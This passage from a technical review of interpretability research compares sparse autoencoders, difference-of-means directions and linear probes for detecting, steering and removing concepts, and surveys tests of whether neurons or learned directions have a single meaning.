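The difference of means beat SAEs at both detection and steering, although the concepts came from the SAEs' own features. Using the labelled examples to choose the SAE feature closed most of the gap in detection, so the SAEs often contained a suitable feature but the automatic description pointed to the wrong one. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Counting words detected concepts about as well, so the detection test doesn't require much understanding of the text.

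The linear classifier was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, as one would expect of a filter.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to mention particular words and miss more abstract meanings. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation a year later and reported much better steering from GemmaScope features.

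They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each SAE feature and tag, they compared the posts on which the feature was often active with the posts that carried the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as features that were unlikely to steer well according to a separate score, then kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. They chose the method's settings using one layer of Gemma-2-9B and seven forums, and also evaluated the method on another layer and four more forums.

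Features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on this model. Prompting still worked better than steering. When the researchers amplified a feature labelled "dinosaur" and asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model generated "Dino Academy" and "Fossil Hunters".

Jørgensen and Hansen's method differed from AxBench's in several ways, but most of the differences probably mattered little. They used sparser SAEs, but found in their own comparison that sparsity made little difference. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all, although Wu and colleagues report that AxBench chose it separately for each concept. The strongest evidence is that when Jørgensen and Hansen applied their procedure to 100 random features with the old descriptions,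 the scores were about as low as those in AxBench.

The remaining difference is how features and labels are chosen. AxBench starts from a list of concepts and tests whether each method can produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen start from the SAE and keep the features that best fit a human label, which is an easier test. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen took most of their baselines from AxBench without rerunning them on the new concepts, so nobody knows how well the difference of means would have done. Their method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B.

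The two results are compatible. Some SAE features have a clear meaning and a strong effect on the output, and researchers can use human labels to find them. For a concept chosen in advance, a difference of means is the safer choice because the SAE may not have a suitable feature.

### SwordBench

Zaigrajew and colleagues compare methods on image models, where they test whether one can remove a concept without doing other damage. They remove a direction $v$ by subtracting its part of the activation vector:

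$$\bar{a} = a - (v \cdot a)\, v$$

Their main test uses DINOv2 and the celebrity portraits, with labels for 39 attributes. A small classifier predicts from the activations whether the person is male. The researchers remove an attribute's direction from portraits that do not show the attribute and measure how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier loses, which would ideally be zero. They also measure how well each direction detects its attribute, using AUC, and its highest similarity to another attribute's direction.

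| Method | Detection | Highest similarity | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| Logistic regression on SAE features | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Difference of means on SAE features | 0.83 | 0.84 | 16.2 |
| SAS (filtered) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 3.70 |
| S&PTopK (filtered) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
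| SAE-AurA (filtered) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The SVM did best overall. The difference of means probably did damage because of entanglement. For attributes such as beards and neckties, the groups also differ in sex, and the classifier needs that information.

Computing the difference of means on SAE features changed almost nothing. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the difference between two average feature vectors gives the difference between the average reconstructions. If the SAE reconstructs the activations well, this is nearly the same as the difference of means computed directly on the activations.

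An SAE can help only if the analyst discards some of its features. SAS drops features that are active both with and without the concept, then takes a difference of means. S&PTopK uses one classifier to pick the 16 most useful features, fits a second classifier to them, and combines the features' encoder weights. SAE-AurA weights each feature by how well it detects the concept on its own and discards features that do no better than guessing. All three methods caused much less damage than the unfiltered difference of means, but only SAE-AurA caused less than the SVM.

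SAE-AurA's result is odd because each attribute's direction was almost identical to another attribute's. These directions might consist mostly of something all portraits share, with only a small part specific to each attribute. Removing them would then have little effect on either the classifier or the attribute. The test can't rule this out, because a method that changed nothing would lose no accuracy.

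To measure whether removal works, Zaigrajew and colleagues used images with printed watermarks, such as the word "husky" on photographs of cats. They had each image with and without the watermark, so they could calculate the share of the accuracy lost to the watermark that removal failed to recover. A score of 0 means complete recovery and 1 means no improvement. These results are for SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

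| Method | "Husky" on cats | "Church" on goldfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAT | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SAE-AurA | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| SAS | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Linear SVM | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| S&PTopK | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The ranking is very different. LAT, which takes the main axis of variation among the differences between pairs of activation vectors, was the best method. It had been close to useless on the portraits, with a detection score of 0.56. The difference of means recovered most of the lost accuracy, while the SVM and the filtered SAE methods recovered much less.

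The change of model may account for some of this, but the examples also differed. The researchers computed the watermark directions from 500 pairs of images that were identical except for the watermark. Everything else cancels in such a pair, so the average difference is close to the true shift. The portraits were not paired this way, so the difference also included whatever tended to accompany an attribute. LAT and the difference of means benefit most from clean pairs because, unlike an SVM, they do nothing to cancel other signals.

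When the researchers added blur or random noise instead of a watermark, no method recovered more than about a fifth of the accuracy that SigLIP's classifier had lost, even with pairs. A single direction may be too simple to describe what blur does to an image's activations.

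## Testing whether a direction has a single meaning

AxBench and SwordBench measure how well a direction detects, steers or removes a concept, but showing that a direction has a single meaning requires separate tests. Calling a direction monosemantic can mean three different things, which we can label theme, selectivity and use.

| Claim | Test | What passing shows | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
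| Theme: people see one theme in the top-activating examples | People, or a program standing in for them, pick out examples that do or don't belong | The strongest responses have something recognisable in common | Weaker responses, other datasets, and whether the network uses the theme |
| Selectivity: the direction responds to that theme and nothing else | Label inputs from the whole range of activations, including new datasets | A high reading is a reliable sign of the theme | Kinds of input that nobody tested, and whether later layers use the reading |
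| Use: the network uses the direction for that one thing | Change or remove the direction and see which outputs change | The outputs that change depend on the direction | Other jobs the direction may do in tasks that nobody tested |

Suppose that 5,000 images activate a direction to some degree, and someone checks all of them for apples.

| Activation | Images | Images with apples |
| --- | --- | --- |
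| 8 to 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 to 8 | 450 | 270 |
| 0 to 4 | 4,500 | 450 |

The top 50 images all show apples, so the theme is clear. But only 770 of the 5,000 images (15 per cent) show apples, so the direction is not selective. Ignoring activations below 8 would make it selective but would miss 720 of the 770 apple images. Superposition makes weak responses to other images hard to avoid, because even an exactly right direction responds to features that overlap with it.

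TCAV tests whether a network uses a direction, but a direction for "apple or sport" could still get a high TCAV score for a category of apples. Showing that the network uses a direction only for apples would require removing it and finding that apples become harder to recognise while everything else stays the same. Real interventions seldom have such an isolated effect. Bağcı and colleagues' edited image descriptions, for example, were missing unrelated objects. Conversely, a direction might respond only to apples but have no effect because later layers don't use it.

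### Intruder and matching tests

In an intruder test, a person sees several examples that strongly activate a direction and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the word list "one, two, three, elephant" as an example. In one earlier study the paper reviews, people found the intruder 57 per cent of the time with lists from ordinary word vectors and 71 per cent with lists from sparse versions of those vectors. In another, the score rose from 46 to 92 per cent.

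A high score shows that the examples share a theme that the intruder lacks. The score is less informative when the intruder is easy to spot, as may have been the case in O'Mahony and colleagues' study. An intruder with the same background or colours as the other images would reveal more about what the direction represents.

The theme can also depend on what else is in the list. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. People infer the context from the examples, so a short list may have more than one possible theme.

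Intruder tests check whether the examples that activate a direction belong together, but not whether the direction responds to everything else that fits the theme. A related task comes closer to testing this by giving people a single input and asking them to match it to the right units.

In a matching test designed by Borowski and others, a person sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new images also activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Doing better than that shows that people can recognise the theme in an image they haven't seen, although in the usual version that image also comes from the top of the unit's activation range.

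### Similarity scores and automated descriptions

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scores a direction by the average similarity between its top five images. The paper measures similarity in three ways: by average colour, by whether the images share a category label, and by LPIPS, which compares the images' activations in a separate image network.

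They also automated the matching test. Their program chooses whichever of the two new images is more similar to one of the nine top images. They compared its choices with human responses that Zimmermann and others had collected for a ResNet50. Agreement, measured as an AUC (0.5 is chance), reached 0.71 in early layers but was lower in later ones. The program is therefore a rough substitute for people in early layers and a poor one in the later layers where objects appear.

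Similarity scores can also miss an abstract theme, as CLIP's did with Dreyer and colleagues' neuron for triangular shapes. They also favour directions with narrow meanings, so a direction for one breed of dog will usually score higher than a direction for dogs, although both have a single meaning.

Automated description, as in NeuronScope, uses a language model to describe what a direction responds to. The description's score is the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the actual activations.

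Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this method to SAEs trained on image models. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and use a model to caption each patch. They then give the language model Gemma the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature, and Gemma generates a description of it. Gemma then predicts the activations for the patches of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The random images make this partly a test of selectivity, because a description that is too broad will predict activations where there are none. But because so many of the images come from the two extremes, the method tests the middle of the activation range very little.

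The evidence that these scores match human judgment is thin. In a survey, 16 participants described two SAE features and predicted their activations. Their scores for individual images correlated with Gemma's at 0.62, but this was based on only 14 images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma predicted the activations better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for a feature that responded to branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for one that responded to water. In a separate check, shuffling the captions reduced the average score to about zero, so the method depends on what the captions contain.

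### Neurons against random directions

Researchers disagreed early on about whether single neurons are more meaningful than other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that most activated random directions, using a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. For example, the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole, not to individual neurons.

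They judged the themes by eye, using only the top images. They noted that this kind of analysis does not explain how a direction behaves on other inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with labels. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, and compared the area above the threshold with the area of each concept:

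$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both}}{\text{area covered by at least one}}$$

"Network Dissection" counts a neuron as a detector of its best-matching concept if the intersection over union between the image regions where the neuron is highly active and the regions labeled with that concept exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its neurons detect.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new axis was a random mixture of neurons. The number of concepts detected fell by 80 per cent, and it fell less with smaller rotations. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant loss of detected concepts in two more AlexNets, one of them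 trained on ImageNet.

The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. A random direction can have top images with a recognisable theme and still not match any labelled concept closely enough to pass the pixel test. Bau and colleagues' test is more demanding because it covers every position where the activation is high, but it misses neurons for concepts that are not among the labels.

A neuron can also pass without being selective. If its high-activation area and the concept each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels, the concept only has to overlap 7.7 per cent of that area for an IoU of 0.04. A neuron with two meanings can pass too, because Bau and colleagues keep only the best-matching concept for each neuron.

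The results show that neurons in these networks match human concepts far more often than they would by chance. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that this happens even for concepts nobody labelled during training, such as trees in a network trained only to classify scenes. But the rotation experiment compared neurons with random directions, which are a weak baseline. It leaves open whether directions chosen for their meaning would match concepts better than neurons do.

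### Neurons against learned directions

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tested whether directions have a single meaning in an early, 256-neuron layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They clustered the activation vectors with k-means and used the clusters as directions. The top images for these directions were more similar to each other than the top images for neurons or for directions from PCA, non-negative matrix factorisation and an SAE.

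Klindt and colleagues made the automated matching test harder by drawing images from nearer the middle of each direction's range. Accuracy fell for both neurons and directions, but it remained higher for directions. This is better evidence of selectivity than top images alone. The directions' advantage was largest when the program matched images by colour and smaller when it matched them by category, so some of the directions may represent little more than colour.

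They found a similar gap in an untrained network, so clustering can produce directions that are more coherent than the neurons even when the network has learned nothing. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from learned features. The experiment also used a program in place of new participants, so it has that program's weaknesses.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised March 2026) ran the matching test with people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 participants online, and 392 completed the experiments successfully. The researchers tested 80 neurons from 43 layers of a ResNet50 and 80 from 11 layers of a VGG16, both trained on ImageNet. Each participant saw either neurons or directions and completed 40 trials.

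To find a direction to compare with each neuron, they took the 300 images that most activated the neuron and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They preferred this method to SAEs partly because SAEs can learn directions with negative entries, which cannot occur in activations after a ReLU.

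In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer without recognising the theme. For example, if all the images in the low-activation panel showed monkeys, they could reject the image of a monkey. For the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose low-activation images from the same categories as the high-activation ones, or from related categories.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
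| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and they look larger when corrected for guessing. If people either recognise the theme or choose at random, an accuracy of $p$ means they recognise it in a share $2p - 1$ of trials. With matched categories, this share rises from 52 to 70 per cent in the ResNet50 and from 54 to 63 per cent in the VGG16.

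When participants saw directions, they recognised themes more easily in deeper layers, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between accuracy and depth. For neurons, the correlations were weaker and not significant. The two networks were about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, but the ResNet50 was more interpretable when judged by directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in the ResNet50, whose directions were spread over slightly more neurons.

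They also tested whether the network uses each neuron or direction by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. Directions mattered about as much as neurons in the ResNet50 and slightly more in the VGG16. This shows that the class score is sensitive to the directions, but not that each direction has a single meaning.

The design somewhat favours the directions, because each one tested represents the most common theme among a neuron's top images, and the comparison leaves out the other nine. Both conditions also draw on a set of 2,900 images selected by how strongly they activate the neuron. The experiments show that people recognise a neuron's main theme more easily after the method separates it from the rest, but not whether the direction responds to other things outside that set. The researchers report that they were only partly successful in matching the categories.

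### Ratings of SAE features in vision models

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE features in DINOv3, a large image model. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of an SAE. For each unit, the researchers steered a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, towards pictures that activated the unit, rather than searching for the images that activated it most. GPT-5.4 rated how clear the shared concept was in four pictures per unit, from 1 to 4.

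The average rating was 2.90 for SAE features and 2.24 for neurons. With a success threshold of 2.5, 74 per cent of the features and 28 per cent of the neurons passed. A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to the choice of units, but the result depends on both the generator and the judge. When the researchers used a diffusion model trained only on faces, the pictures for SAE features dropped in quality.

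No people rated the neurons. In a related test of the same method, four people rated pictures for 100 SAE features, and their individual averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. This spread is almost twice the gap between neurons and features in GPT-5.4's ratings. One judge's ratings are useful for comparing two sets of units, but they are weak evidence of how many features are clear in absolute terms.

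Zhou and colleagues also describe a feature whose apparent theme depends on how strongly it is active. Pictures that activate it weakly show green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball, while those that activate it strongly always show a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call it a ball feature and miss its response to courts. The label "tennis" would cover both, so whether this feature has one meaning or two depends partly on the label.

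Chiaburu and colleagues used their automated descriptions to score 27 SAEs across three designs, three image models and three datasets. All the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, accounting for at least 89 per cent of the variance, but their average description scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. They also computed the Monosemanticity Score, a similarity-based measure that Pach and others had checked against human judgments. The two scores did not correlate noticeably with each other, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or the angles between directions.

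At least one of the two scores, and possibly both, must therefore measure something other than a single meaning. The comparison uses averages for whole SAEs, so the scores might still agree on individual features. A description score may also be low because the captioning model's captions leave out much of what a patch shows.

### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the theme shared by a neuron's top examples often doesn't hold in another dataset. They ran sentences from four sources through the language model BERT and looked at the ten that most activated each neuron in the last layer. Their finding is a problem for all the tests that rely on top examples, because those tests assume that the theme would hold across datasets.

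For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list on its own would have suggested a simple meaning for the neuron.

Two people examined each list without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, 82 per cent for random directions and 14 per cent for random sentences. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

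Part of the explanation is geometric. For any two activation vectors $a$ and $b$ and any direction $d$ of length 1,

$$|a \cdot d - b \cdot d| \le \lVert a - b \rVert$$

so vectors that are close together have similar projections onto every direction. In BERT, sentences with nearby vectors also tend to have similar meanings. The top of a list can therefore come from one small neighbourhood and share a theme, even if the direction doesn't represent that theme.

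Suppose one dataset has questions about songs at (4, 0) and about jobs at (1, 0), while another has dates at (4, 9) and sport at (1, 9). Along the direction (1, 0), songs come top in the first dataset and dates in the second, both with a projection of 4. An analyst with only one dataset would name the direction after songs or dates, depending on which dataset it was. BERT's vectors for sentences from four datasets were separated in a similar way, and a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a vector came from.

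The annotators were another source of error. Some found patterns in little more than half of the lists they saw, and others in nearly all. Unusual sentences also contributed. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the places in the top-ten lists, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

Some directions were consistently related to particular words. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five levels and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the levels. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed this trend. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore has directions that keep their meaning across datasets, but top examples are a poor way to find them.

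Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one language model and mostly its last layer, so the illusion may be weaker in image classifiers. It would still explain why random directions looked so meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues. It also limits what we can conclude from O'Mahony and colleagues' concept vectors, because they computed and inspected the vectors using only ImageNet images.

Comparisons between neurons and directions are less vulnerable to this kind of illusion, since both are tested on the same images. An illusion that affects both equally cannot explain why people did better with directions in Colin and colleagues' experiments, but it could still make both seem closer to having a single meaning than they are. Two easy checks would help. One is to repeat the test on a second, quite different dataset. The other is to include random directions, to show how often a theme appears when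 there is no reason to expect one.

### When training produces monosemantic neurons

With artificial data, researchers know every feature in advance and can measure selectivity over the whole range. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used such data to study when neurons come to respond to one thing without researchers applying any method to separate their meanings.

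The inputs fall into clusters. The first experiment has 25, each with one coordinate that identifies it and another that determines the correct answer. The networks have a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and learn to predict the answer without being told which cluster an input belongs to.

The researchers call a neuron specialised if its weights lie almost entirely on the two coordinates of one cluster. They call a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy comes from that cluster. The energy is the average squared activation, summed over the clusters. The table gives both shares for four activation functions, excluding neurons that contribute little to the output. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate.

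| Activation function | Specialised | Monosemantic, among specialised | Both, 25 clusters | Both, 50 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 10% | 22% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% | 36% | 49% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% | 42% | 75% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% | 41% | 27% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the directions for different clusters were no longer all at right angles. Random weights would produce almost no specialised neurons in either experiment, so the many neurons with a single meaning came from training, although nothing in the objective directly rewarded this.

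Specialised neurons are not always monosemantic, because the coordinate that determines the answer for one cluster also varies in the others. Take a neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2)$$

where $x_1$ is about 1 in the neuron's own cluster and about 0 elsewhere, and $x_2$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every cluster. The neuron's weights are perfectly specialised. Yet it fires for about half of the inputs from the other 24 clusters, and only about 11 per cent of its energy comes from its own. If the neuron instead computes

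$$\text{ReLU}(0.95\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 - 0.6)$$

the share rises to about 91 per cent, because most inputs from other clusters no longer reach the threshold. Two neurons can therefore read exactly the same features and differ greatly in selectivity.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that in an idealised version of the task, with very small initial weights, every neuron turns towards a single cluster early in training. Which cluster depends on the neuron's random starting weights. The proof covers only this specialisation, so the evidence for monosemantic neurons comes from the experiments.

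These networks had thousands of neurons for at most 50 clusters, so superposition was unnecessary. A layer of an image classifier may have to represent far more features than it has neurons, and photographs do not fall into such well-separated groups. The experiments make it less surprising that some neurons in real networks, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, seem to have a single meaning, but they cannot show how common such neurons are.
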